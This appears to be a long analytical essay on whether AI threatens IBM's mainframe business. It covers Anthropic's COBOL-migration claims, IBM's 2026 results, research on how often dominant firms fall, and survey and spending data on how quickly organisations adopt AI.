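In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its coding tool, Claude Code, could do much of that work. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) describes how the tool reads all the code, traces how data moves between programs, and writes down what each part does. The bank's engineers then decide what to move first. The tool translates one component at a time into a modern language such as Java, and tests check that the new version gives the same results as the old one. Old and new code can run side by side during the change. Anthropic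 says such a project can now take quarters instead of years, though it does not name a customer that has completed one.

IBM's shares fell 13.2 per cent on the day of the announcement, their worst day since October 2000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*.

Thomas (2026), who runs IBM's software business, replied the same day in *Lost in Translation*, arguing that translating the code leaves most of the work undone. The programs depend on a particular database, security system and transaction manager, which IBM has spent decades fitting to the hardware. A bank that leaves the mainframe must replace all of them and redesign how it stores its data. Thomas also pointed out that about 40 per cent of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems, so some of the code that AI translates was never on a mainframe.

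Both companies have something to sell. The analyst firm Futurum Group was closer to IBM's position, though it did not think IBM's own AI tool solved the whole problem either. Its *IBM vs. Anthropic* says that AI speeds up the analysis and conversion of code, but that a migration also needs plans for moving the data, proof that the new system behaves like the old one, and changes in how people work, which Bresnahan and Greenstein call co-invention. Futurum was judging the tools of early 2026, and AI models have since become considerably better at long software projects.

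A short calculation helps to show what is at stake. Let *s* be the share of a migration's cost that AI can reduce, and suppose AI makes that part *k* times cheaper. Compared with the old cost, the new cost is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*.

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show how much faster a computer gets if only part of its work speeds up. If understanding and rewriting the code is 60 per cent of a migration's cost and AI cuts that part by 90 per cent, the migration still costs 46 per cent of the original amount. If AI did that part for free, the migration would cost 40 per cent. To cut a three-year project to nine months, when its steps follow one another, AI would have to save at least 75 per cent of the original time.

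So translation can matter, as Anthropic says, even if it is only part of the job, as Thomas says. A bank that would gain 60 from leaving the mainframe will not pay 100 to leave, but it might pay 46. Lower switching costs could also hurt IBM even if no customers leave, because a customer that can credibly threaten to leave can bargain harder for a lower price.

AI also makes it cheaper to stay. Thomas cites a social insurance organisation that used IBM's tool to look for superfluous COBOL code and cut the task from about eight hours to closer to 30 minutes. If a bank wanted to leave mainly because nobody understood its programs any more, a tool that explains them weakens that reason.

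So far, only investors' opinion has clearly changed, and it has moved in both directions. IBM's shares closed at $223.35 on the day of Anthropic's announcement and stood above $306 on 7 July, over a third higher. Krishna's figure of 85 per cent, also from July, shows no general move away from the mainframe. But a bank that began migrating in March would probably still have been running its old machines in July, even if the migration was going as fast as Anthropic says.

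### The share fall of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 IBM published preliminary second-quarter results, and its shares fell by 25 per cent. It was the stock's worst day since 1968, according to TechSpot's *IBM's stock just had its worst day since 1968* (2026). Revenue had risen 1 per cent to about $17.2 billion, but analysts had expected nearly $17.6 billion. Net income had fallen by about 1 per cent to $2.2 billion. Unlike in 1993, IBM was still making nearly as much money as a year before, so investors were mostly lowering their expectations of its future earnings.

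IBM released its full results on 22 July, including a 42 per cent fall in mainframe sales (IBM, 2026). The company also lowered its forecast of revenue growth for the year from more than 5 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. Its finance chief, James Kavanaugh, attributed the whole reduction to the infrastructure unit, which includes mainframes, and its associated software (Constantin, 2026, *IBM cuts full-year sales outlook after mainframe demand drops 42 percent*).

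IBM said customers had postponed mainframe purchases to pay for other hardware. AI data centre construction had made servers, storage and memory scarce, and in the last weeks of June customers hurried to buy them before prices rose further. Krishna added that worries about cybersecurity had distracted customers. The Straits Times' *IBM shares plunge 25% as customers shift spending to AI* (2026) connects those worries to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks.

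Some of IBM's own figures support this account. Its sales of other servers and storage rose 37 per cent in the same quarter, so customers were buying that kind of equipment. SiliconANGLE's *IBM cuts outlook as software and mainframe weakness weighs on results* (2026) reports that about a third of the delayed business had closed by 22 July, and Krishna described much of the demand as "deferred, not destroyed".

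But Krishna did not put all the blame on customers. He wrote that IBM had "faltered" and that most of the shortfall came from large deals that failed to close on time. A company in this position would also much rather report delayed deals than lost customers. The Citigroup analyst Mark Zhang thought the results would add to investors' fear that IBM would lose out because of AI. A report that Starbucks might replace some IBM software had already increased that fear.

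### A product cycle

IBM's product cycle is another, more ordinary explanation. Mainframe customers tend to upgrade when IBM releases a new model, so sales jump after a launch and then drop. The z17 came out in the second quarter of 2025, and IBM (2025) reported that mainframe sales in that quarter were 70 per cent higher than a year earlier.

If mainframe sales in the second quarter of 2024 were 100, they were 170 a year later, and the 42 per cent fall that followed took them to about 99. The fall that alarmed investors therefore returned sales almost to their level of two years earlier.

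The cycle does not explain the whole decline. IBM knew about the z17's strong start and had warned investors in April to expect a decline, but the result was worse than it had planned for. Sales in 2024 are also a rather low baseline, because the previous model, the z16, was then two years old and past its best sales. Sales of Transaction Processing, IBM's software mainly for mainframes, fell 8 per cent after rising only 1 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. They were therefore about 7 per cent below their 2024 level, and there was no earlier boom to explain the drop. SiliconANGLE attributes it to delayed licence agreements, which fits IBM's account better than it fits an explanation based on the cycle.

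The next results were a partial test. On 21 October, IBM (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue had grown 5 per cent, and that Transaction Processing had recovered while mainframe sales were still falling.

| Change from a year earlier | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | +70% | −42% | −20% |
| Transaction Processing software | +1% | −8% | +9% |
| Other servers and storage | −15% | +37% | +31% |

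The recovery in software is consistent with customers having only postponed their licences. The continued fall in mainframe sales fits the product cycle, since 2025 as a whole was a strong year. Customers could also be leaving slowly, which would fit the same fall. But a company that had decided to leave would have little reason to sign a new software agreement, unless it needed the software during the years the move would take.

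The third quarter was better than analysts had forecast. Wheatley (2026), in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back*, reports that the shares rose more than 4 per cent before the results came out but lost the whole gain shortly afterwards. IBM also left its growth forecast at 4 to 5 per cent instead of restoring the earlier one, so it apparently did not expect to make up all of June's shortfall by the end of the year.

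One quarter's sales are not enough to tell whether customers are finally giving up the mainframe. Krishna said the delay involved "tens of large transactions", so a quarter can look good or bad depending on when a dozen banks sign their contracts. Quarterly sales also belong to the third measure, new purchases, which can fall sharply while the fourth, the retirement of machines, hardly changes, as happened in the early 1990s.

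Better evidence that customers are leaving would be a fall in installed capacity over several years, or a weak launch of the model after the z17, because customers who had only postponed an upgrade would buy that model. IBM released its last two mainframes about three years apart, so the launch may not come until 2028.

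## Whether IBM's fall is typical

IBM's history shows that a very large and well-run company can fall quickly, but not how often this happens. The story would read the same even if only one leading firm in twenty ever fell this way.

To estimate how often dominant firms fall as IBM did, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases that provides a starting estimate. For example, a builder estimating how long an extension will take can start with how long the last twenty took, then consider what is unusual about this house. The starting estimate will be poor if the builder remembers only the three that ended in court.

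### How cases become famous

Suppose 100 leading firms face an important new technology. Twenty fall dramatically, while the other 80 adapt or shrink slowly for ordinary reasons such as pension costs. Business writers write about half of the firms that fell and one in twenty of the others. Their readers know of ten falls and four other outcomes, and may conclude that 71 per cent of leading firms fall, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

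More generally, if writers are *m* times as likely to tell the story of a fall as of any other outcome, then

odds of a fall among famous cases = *m* × true odds of a fall.

In the example, *m* is 10, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 10 to 4. Nobody knows *m* for real companies, so a forecaster can't correct the odds by dividing by it.

IBM's own history is an example of the effect. People who write about the fall of dominant firms rarely mention that IBM kept its lead when computers replaced punched-card machines.

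Writers can also choose only successful innovations as examples. Anthony (2025), in *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, draws five lessons for AI from the history of the transistor, McDonald's, the Model T, the printing press and a Singapore bank. He had been researching a book on innovations that changed the world. Studying such innovations helps explain how they succeeded, but not how many equally promising ones changed nothing. Anthony is careful about this, and calls disruptive change "predictably unpredictable".

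One way around the problem is to use a long list of inventions instead of a few stories. Crouzet, He and colleagues (2025), in *Why Don’t Old Firms Do New Things?*, collected 10,876 twentieth-century inventions from the titles of Wikipedia articles. They used a language model to judge whether the first company to make each invention a commercial success was less than ten years old. Older firms' share of the successes was roughly comparable to their share of employment, which is about 80 per cent. DuPont, for example, was more than 100 years old when it introduced nylon.

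By this count, old firms are not especially bad at new technology. But the count includes only inventions well known enough to have a Wikipedia article, and a firm that counts as old may still be new to the market it enters. Amazon, for example, counts as old because it was 12 when it launched its cloud service, but it was new to IBM's market and had no mainframes to protect.

### The disk-drive industry

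The best-known systematic study of fallen incumbents is about makers of computer disk drives. For *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) compiled the specifications of every model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. He chose the industry because its products and firms came and went quickly, which a friend had told him was also why geneticists study fruit flies.

In Christensen's data, established firms led every time a new technology gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, even when the work was difficult and expensive. This did not support his first suspicion, that technology was changing too fast for the leading firms. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on a better kind of read-write head. Of some sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to start with that technology, and all four failed commercially.

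The leaders fell when drives got smaller. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and cost $3,000, or $50 per megabyte. The new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost $2,000, or $200 per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no use for it, but it fitted into a desktop computer. Small drives then improved until they were good enough for larger machines, the pattern Christensen called disruptive.

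The leaders had listened to their customers and invested heavily in what those customers asked for, and he concluded that they had not become "passive, arrogant, or risk-averse". His work therefore fits poorly with the argument's third premise, that caution brings incumbents down, though people often cite it as support.

His survival figures are weak evidence that being an incumbent made failure much more likely, because most newcomers failed too. Of the 17 firms in the disk-drive industry in 1976, 16 (94 per cent) had failed or been sold by 1995, leaving only IBM's own operation. Another 129 firms entered during those years, and 109 of them (84 per cent) failed. The newcomers' failure rate was somewhat lower, but they also had less time, on average, in which to fail.

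### Lepore's criticism and the replies

In June 2014 the historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory of disruption in *The New Yorker*, and Slate (2014) summarised her main objections. Seagate, which Christensen presented as a typical victim, was still one of the leading disk-drive makers, while many of the firms that had supposedly beaten it were gone. US Steel was still the largest American steel producer, and Lepore thought its troubles had more to do with labour problems than with the small mills Christensen blamed. She also thought the theory was circular, because its supporters could explain any failure afterwards by saying the firm had not disrupted itself.

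She also objected to how Christensen measured success. He counted a disk-drive firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any single year from 1977 to 1989, so a firm that passed this mark and collapsed two years later still counted as a success.

Christensen called the article "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. Lepore had held the quick failure of an investment fund against him, but he denied having launched or managed it. He partly agreed with her on one point, telling an interviewer that people had twisted the word "disruption" to justify whatever they already wanted to do.

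Michael Raynor, who wrote a second book with Christensen, gave a fuller reply in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. He argued that every definition of success is arbitrary because every firm eventually fails, and that Lepore had not shown that a different threshold would change the results. He also compared US Steel with Nucor, which began with small mills making cheap reinforcing bars. In 1966 US Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor had $21 million. By 2012 US Steel had $19.3 billion and Nucor had $19.4 billion.

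Raynor is right that Lepore did not test the threshold. His steel figures also show that US Steel could survive and still have its position seriously weakened. But his defence gives up much of what people usually take from the theory. He describes it as a theory of how entrants succeed, which does not require any incumbent to go bankrupt, and he says that case studies cannot test predictions about probabilities. To test them, he relies on his own experiments with a portfolio of new businesses launched by Intel, in which students and executives predicted success up to 50 per cent more accurately when they used the theory. Those experiments tested predictions about new businesses, so they do not show how often leading firms fall.

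Slate's own verdict was that Lepore's hand-picked counterexamples did no more to refute the theory than Christensen's hand-picked examples did to prove it.

### Asking experts about the theory's own examples

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked all 77 cases in Christensen's first book and its sequel, rather than trade individual examples. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), they report asking at least one expert on each case whether it had four elements the theory calls for. They did not mention disruption until the end of each interview. When experts on the same case disagreed, the researchers accepted the answer that favoured the theory.

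| Element | Cases that had it | Cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 | 24 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 60 |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 | 30 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 | 29 |
| All four | 7 | 70 |

The second element, that incumbents had given customers more than they needed, failed most often. When asked whether this was true of surgeons before less invasive methods arrived, an expert on surgery wondered if it would mean "too little risk of death". King and Baatartogtokh had expected computing to fit better, but their experts thought computer makers rarely exceeded customers' needs either. Apple, for instance, used the Macintosh's powerful processor to make the machine easier for beginners to use.

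People often quote the last row of the table, which shows that seven of the 77 cases, or 9 per cent, had all four elements of the theory. This is a harsh test of the theory because a case has to meet all four conditions. If the elements were unrelated, about four cases would have had them all by chance. Seven is not many more, which is a problem for a theory that says the elements occur together.

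The fourth row is more useful for judging whether IBM was typical. Established firms lost a substantial share of their market in 48 of the 77 cases, or 62 per cent. Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases to illustrate disruption, so the figure for all firms facing a new technology is probably lower. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative and biased in the theory's favour. He also says that he and Baatartogtokh interviewed 82 experts, 58 per cent of them academics. With about one expert per case, many of the verdicts must rest on one person's judgement.

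The experts also suggested causes that have little to do with how managers react to new technology. Pension and health-care promises had crippled the American steel companies. In at least 40 per cent of cases, business conditions had changed to favour very large operations, so only a few firms, old or new, could survive.

In at least 30 per cent of cases, the established firms were outnumbered. If five incumbents and 95 entrants all try to find the best way to sell books online, and each has the same chance of finding it, an entrant will win 95 times out of 100. The incumbents will look slow and foolish afterwards, although each was as capable as any of its rivals. The 17 disk-drive makers of 1976 faced 129 newcomers, so with equal chances a newcomer would have won about 88 per cent of the time.

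### Why disk-drive incumbents were late

Igami reexamined the disk drive industry to find out why established firms were slow to adopt new drive sizes. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013), a draft of the study, describes records of 178 firms over 23 years. Only about half of the established firms ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than the entrants. The firms that never moved disappeared gradually as demand for their old drives shrank.

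He considered three influences on an incumbent's timing. Fear of harming its existing sales, known as Arrow's replacement effect, should make it wait. Competition should make it hurry, since moving first can discourage rivals from entering. Its development costs could have either effect, depending on whether long experience lowers them or bureaucracy raises them.

To separate these influences, Igami built a model of the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives:

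1. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would replace one size with the other.
2. From this he calculated how much profit a firm would make with old drives, new drives or both, for any number of competitors.
3. He worked out what development costs would best explain when incumbents and entrants actually moved.
4. He ran the model again with firms ignoring one influence at a time.

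Incumbents turned out to have a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to move early, but they held back because the new drives would take sales from their old ones. In the published version, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57 per cent of the adoption gap between incumbents and entrants to this effect. For example, if the share of entrants that had adopted the new drive by some date was 20 percentage points higher than the share of incumbents, the gap would have been under 9 points had incumbents ignored the effect on their old drives.

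The model assumes that firms look ahead and maximise profit, so it does not account separately for managers' fear. But if managers had been generally reluctant to try new things, incumbents should have behaved as though development cost them more than it cost new entrants, and Igami estimated that it cost them less. He suggests that much of what other researchers have called organisational inertia may be a sensible wish to protect existing sales.

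IBM's case looks different. Bresnahan and colleagues largely rejected this explanation for its trouble with PCs and attributed the trouble more to the conflict between two businesses that shared one reputation. A firm that makes 5.25-inch drives and starts making 3.5-inch ones sells a similar component to similar customers, so it is less likely to face such a conflict.

### Technologies that need a different kind of worker

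Crouzet and colleagues counted inventions and also tested whether old firms struggle most when a new technology requires a different style of work. In their example, established carmakers could add new hardware without much difficulty, but software needed engineers who valued flexibility and creativity more than avoiding errors.

In their model, a firm builds up rules as it solves problems in its old business. When it starts a new one, managers on the two sides sometimes disagree about how to handle a problem, and the new managers must spend time justifying their solution against the old rules. If Δ is the difference in working style and γ is the time it takes to settle a disagreement, which rises with the number of rules, the share of time the new managers have left for productive work is

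1 − γ × Δ.

If Δ is 0.4, an old firm with a γ of 0.5 loses 20 per cent of its new managers' time, while a young firm with a γ of 0.1 loses 4 per cent.

To measure Δ for real industries, the researchers compared the text of new patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They used this comparison to predict which occupations would grow or shrink over the next five years. They then used government ratings of 16 characteristics, such as attention to detail and adaptability, to calculate how far each industry's overall style would shift.

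The results cover 2003 to 2019. Venture capitalists invested about 40 per cent more in industries where the predicted shift was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) larger. Among listed companies, the same difference was associated with sales growth over five years that was about 2 percentage points higher for a five-year-old firm and about 2.6 points lower for a fifty-year-old one. The number of patents in an industry made no clear difference to how young firms grew compared with old ones. The researchers say it made no difference to venture investment either, but their estimates show significantly more investment in industries with more breakthrough patents.

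These effects are moderate. A gap of under 5 points in sales growth over five years is a handicap, but it is far less severe than IBM's decline between 1990 and 1993. The pattern fits IBM's experience with the PC, which required quick decisions, outside parts and new sales channels. It also suggests why IBM did so well with System/360, which was a bigger technical gamble than the PC but which IBM could sell and service much as it had its earlier machines.

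### Leading firms as users of new technology

All of this concerns firms that sell a new technology. Market leaders also have to decide whether to use technology sold by others, and their record on this is mixed.

In a 2015 study, Kristina McElheran used Census data to compare market leaders with other American manufacturers in the early years of the commercial internet. Leaders were more likely to buy supplies online but less likely to sell products online. Her explanation is that buying online was a fairly small change that a firm could mostly manage for itself, whereas selling online also affected its customers and required the firm to redesign more of how it worked.

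If leaders were simply cautious, they should have lagged in both. The difference resembles what Bresnahan and Greenstein found among mainframe users, where the sites with the most to reorganise moved last. Adopting early also does not guarantee staying ahead, and McElheran's comparison does not cover how the leaders fared afterwards.

### How long firms last

Studies of how long companies survive might provide a base rate for their fall. Madeleine Daepp and three colleagues published one of the largest in 2015, using records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They found that about half of any group of companies disappeared from the records within roughly a decade. The risk of disappearing hardly depended on a company's age and was similar in every business sector.

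With a constant risk and a half-life of ten years, the share of companies still present after *t* years is

(1/2)^(*t*/10).

That gives 25 per cent after twenty years and 12.5 per cent after thirty. It corresponds to a risk of about 7 per cent a year.

The study counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, whatever the reason, so its death rate doesn't measure how often new technology displaces companies. Many of the dead companies had merged with another or accepted a good offer from a buyer. DEC would count as alive until its sale in 1998, years after it had lost its position, and IBM would count as alive throughout its losses. Most of the 25,000 companies had also never led a market.

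The similar half-life across sectors also suggests that new technology doesn't cause most of these deaths. If it did, companies in fast-changing industries such as computing should disappear much sooner than those in slow-changing ones.

### How long technologies take to spread

Other studies measure diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely between countries and technologies, and was shorter for newer technologies.

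The 45 years is the average lag between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and the start of its adoption in a given country. Comin and Hobijn used an economic model to estimate when adoption began in each country from how use of the technology grew there. The average includes very poor countries. People sometimes quote it as the time a technology takes to spread through an economy, but it leaves out the years between a country's first users and its last.

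Comin later studied those two stages separately with Martí Mestieri. They found that over the past two centuries, rich and poor countries had become more alike in how long a technology took to arrive, but less alike in how intensively they used it once it arrived. So a technology can reach a country quickly and still take a long time to become common there.

We can't tell from any of these lags when an established supplier will fall. The supplier may sell the new technology itself, as DuPont did with nylon, or lose its profits while the technology is still spreading, as IBM did. A writer could quote 45 years to make the future look slow, or the ten-year half-life of companies to make it look fast, but neither number, though real, shows when a supplier will fall.

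### Which cases resemble IBM's

The available sets of firms give quite different answers about how often incumbents fall.

| Set of firms | What counts as a fall | How many fell |
|---|---|---|
| Disk-drive makers of 1976 (Christensen) | Failed or sold by 1995 | 16 of 17 |
| Disk-drive incumbents at each change of size (Igami) | Never made the next size | About half |
| Established firms in the theory's own examples (King and Baatartogtokh) | Lost substantial market share | 48 of 77 |
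| Listed North American companies (Daepp and colleagues) | Stopped reporting sales for any reason | Half in about ten years |

None of these sets is a very good match for IBM. Disk-drive makers sold a component that a computer maker could replace with a competitor's in its next model, whereas IBM sold systems that customers had built their own programs and procedures around. The closest comparisons are other leading suppliers of such systems, including DEC and IBM's mainframe competitors.

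That reference class is small, and its members' fates vary widely. General Electric and RCA had left the computer business by 1971, before small computers were much of a threat. DEC was sold ten years after its peak. IBM lost control of the PC standard in five to seven years but still sells mainframes. The firms also competed for many of the same customers and faced the same new machines, so these nine or ten cases provide less information than nine or ten independent ones would.

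Cases from other industries widen the range further. Nucor took 46 years to overtake US Steel in revenue, even though builders can change steel suppliers without the reprogramming that leaving IBM could require. High switching costs may protect an incumbent, but US Steel kept its lead for decades without them. A forecast based on cases like IBM's should therefore allow for a leader keeping its position for anywhere from about five to 50 years, or never losing it.

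## How fast organisations are taking up AI

Earlier suppliers led their markets for very different lengths of time, so their history gives only a rough idea of how long a market leader lasts. The argument about customers is easier to check, because the US Census Bureau and several companies now track how many firms use AI. Their figures range from about a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they count different things.

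An insurance company, for example, might go through four steps:

1. A claims clerk starts using a chatbot to draft letters.
2. The company pays for AI accounts for its staff.
3. The company lets AI settle simple claims and changes the clerks' jobs to match.
4. Handling a claim costs less, and profit rises.

People may say that the company has "adopted AI" at any of these steps, although years could pass between the first and the last.

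### Employees who use AI

In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of US employees told the polling firm Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent said they used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026).

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

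### Firms that use or pay for AI

Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends about 200,000 US businesses a survey asking whether they used AI in "any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6 per cent said yes for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025. In December 2026 *Fortune* also put the share at a quarter.

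Changes in the question make the longer trend hard to read. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by that measure rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. A broader question then raised the figure to about 18 per cent, so joining the two series shows a sudden jump in use that did not happen. The question changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to start asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

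Willison had gone back to the data because of a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, which appeared to show AI use falling from about 14 to 12 per cent among companies with 250 or more employees. Under the broader question, AI use in the same group rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October, so a dip of a few weeks in this survey is poor evidence that adoption has stalled.

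Payment records give a higher figure. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense-management software, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts the share at 56.8 per cent for October 2026. Ramp's index covers only its customers, although *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes it as covering "all businesses". These customers had already chosen a young financial-technology firm to handle their spending, so they are probably less cautious than most businesses.

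Surveys of executives give even higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the latest survey by the consulting firm McKinsey with figures from Ramp and the Census Bureau. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) makes a similar comparison using a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

| Measure | Share using AI | What counts | Who is in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
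| Census Bureau (Kent Applied) | 24.6% | Any use in the past two weeks | US businesses, September–October 2026 |
| Ramp (Kharazian) | 56.8% | A payment that month | Ramp's US customers, October 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | Firms in four countries, published February 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed (Brown) | About 78% | An executive says the firm uses AI | US firms, weighted by number of employees, late 2025 |
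| McKinsey (Benaich) | Nearly 90% | Regular use in at least one business function | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May–June 2026 |

Brown attributes much of the gap between the Atlanta Fed and the Census Bureau to weighting by employment. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth firm has 910. If only the largest uses AI, 10 per cent of firms use it, but 91 per cent of workers are at a firm that does. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that weighting the Census answers this way raises them from 18 per cent to 32, but that is still far below the Atlanta Fed's 78. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. McKinsey's respondents, for instance, are hardly typical, since 36 per cent of them work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

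Large firms are ahead by most of these measures. In the Census data, 40.7 per cent of the largest firms use AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50 employees. But a large firm has more chances to count as a user, so this lead does not necessarily contradict the claim that big organisations are slow to adopt AI. If every team of ten has a 5 per cent chance of using AI, a ten-person firm has a 5 per cent chance of counting as a user, while a firm with 25 such teams has a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁵).

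### Work reorganised around AI

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for deeper changes in the annual reports of about 500 of the largest American companies. Misleading investors in these reports is illegal, so the researchers hoped they would contain less hype than press releases. They extracted the paragraphs that mentioned AI and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to its strategy and embedded across its operations). For 2025, 11 per cent of the companies scored 5. Another 10 per cent scored 4, meaning that they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances.

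The share of companies that have reorganised their work is probably below even 11 per cent. Technology firms made up about two-thirds of the top group, and a company can score 5 because AI is central to what it sells. Meta's score, for example, rests on a passage that is mostly about ranking posts and helping advertisers.

No bank or insurer in the sample scored 5. Eleven of the 13 banks scored 3, meaning they had built AI into particular products or processes but did not yet emphasise any financial effect. Banks and insurers were also among the last to leave the mainframe in Bresnahan and Greenstein's study. Yet they have been quick to pay for AI. In Ramp's data, according to FRED Blog, finance and insurance rank second to the information sector, which includes software and publishing.

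Organisations that buy AI use it more over time. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined records of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that organisations buy and manage centrally. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as contractors. The amount of text the chatbot produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among customers who already had the product in June 2025, so they accounted for roughly half of the total growth. Use accelerated in early 2026 among both new and old customers. The researchers think this reflects something that affected all customers at once, not just each organisation gradually learning to use the product.

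Six months after an average organisation bought ChatGPT Enterprise, managers and directors made up about 24 per cent of its weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff about 11 per cent. They mostly used it to write documents, do technical work and draft messages. This suggests most of them were doing their existing jobs with a new tool, as the clerk does in the first step.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, compared AI use across the days of the week to check whether companies had handed whole processes to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Such agents would keep working at weekends, and if they did the same amount of work every day, Sunday would account for about 14 per cent of the week's AI use. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the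 same as Sunday's share of card purchases. This check would miss an agent that an employee starts on Monday morning and that finishes by evening, or one that answers customers who mostly write on weekdays. But the result makes it unlikely that many of these companies have agents writing software around the clock.

A small group of companies spends so much more on AI than the rest that an average for the whole economy would describe neither group well. Kharazian reports that the median Ramp customer spends $16.32 a month per employee on AI, while the top 1 per cent spend a median of about $10,200, over 600 times as much. This top group, mostly technology, finance and technical firms backed by venture capital, accounts for 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp customers.

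### Results in profit

In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey reports that 37 per cent of companies saw some effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. Since nearly nine in ten companies used AI, more than half of the users had seen no effect.

*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites a much gloomier estimate from MIT's Project NANDA, which reported in 2025 that about 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. The two figures are compatible. If a company runs twenty pilots and one pays off, 95 per cent of its pilots fail, but it can truthfully tell McKinsey that AI has affected its profit. A pilot that saves money also counts as a failure if nobody measures the savings.

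Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Yu and colleagues found that technology companies with no sign of AI use had an average profit margin of 14.4 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for those with an AI-use score of 3 and 17.4 per cent for those with a score of 5. Companies may have to pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it, which would explain why margins were lower at a score of 3 and higher at 5. But these averages compare different companies over ten years, and very profitable companies may have had more money to spend on AI. The researchers found no clear connection between AI use and revenue per employee.

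### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. They add that most American homes did not have a personal computer until 20 years after the first mass-market model appeared in 1981. The comparison with computers is uneven because a family in 1985 had to spend a large sum on a machine, while an employee today can open a chatbot on a computer that the employer has already paid for.

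A fairer comparison is the share of workers who used each technology in their jobs. The economist Alan Krueger found in a 1993 study that about 25 per cent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and about 37 per cent in 1989. About 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve note that Brown describes.

| Technology | Starting point | Share of US workers using it at work |
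|---|---|---|
| Computers | IBM PC, 1981 | About 25% after 3 years, 37% after 8 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 41% after 3 years |

By this measure, AI is at least five years ahead of where computers were. The real lead over the PC may be larger, because Krueger's figures include people who worked at mainframe terminals, which companies had before 1981. But a payroll clerk with a computer in 1984 probably used it for much of the day, whereas most of today's AI users do not use it daily. For the early comparison, Appel and colleagues rely on a 2024 paper by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found that AI had at first spread about as quickly at work as the PC had. AI was clearly ahead only when they included use outside work.

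Organisations are taking up AI quickly partly because employers spent decades buying computers and connecting them to the internet, so AI companies can now reach those employers' staff without installing anything. That makes the first two steps quick, but the insurer still has to decide who may approve a claim and who is responsible for a mistake.

### Why software developers came first

In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Judging by ChatGPT Enterprise's customers, engineers are a much smaller share of the people who use AI. They spend so much because they give AI long tasks and often use the most expensive models.

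Software was an unusually easy place to start using AI. Programs are text, usually stored in files that an AI tool can read. Developers can often test a change within minutes and restore the previous version if it doesn't work. They are also good judges of the tools, and can start using one without changing many other people's jobs. The engineers who were first to leave mainframes in the 1990s had much the same advantage.

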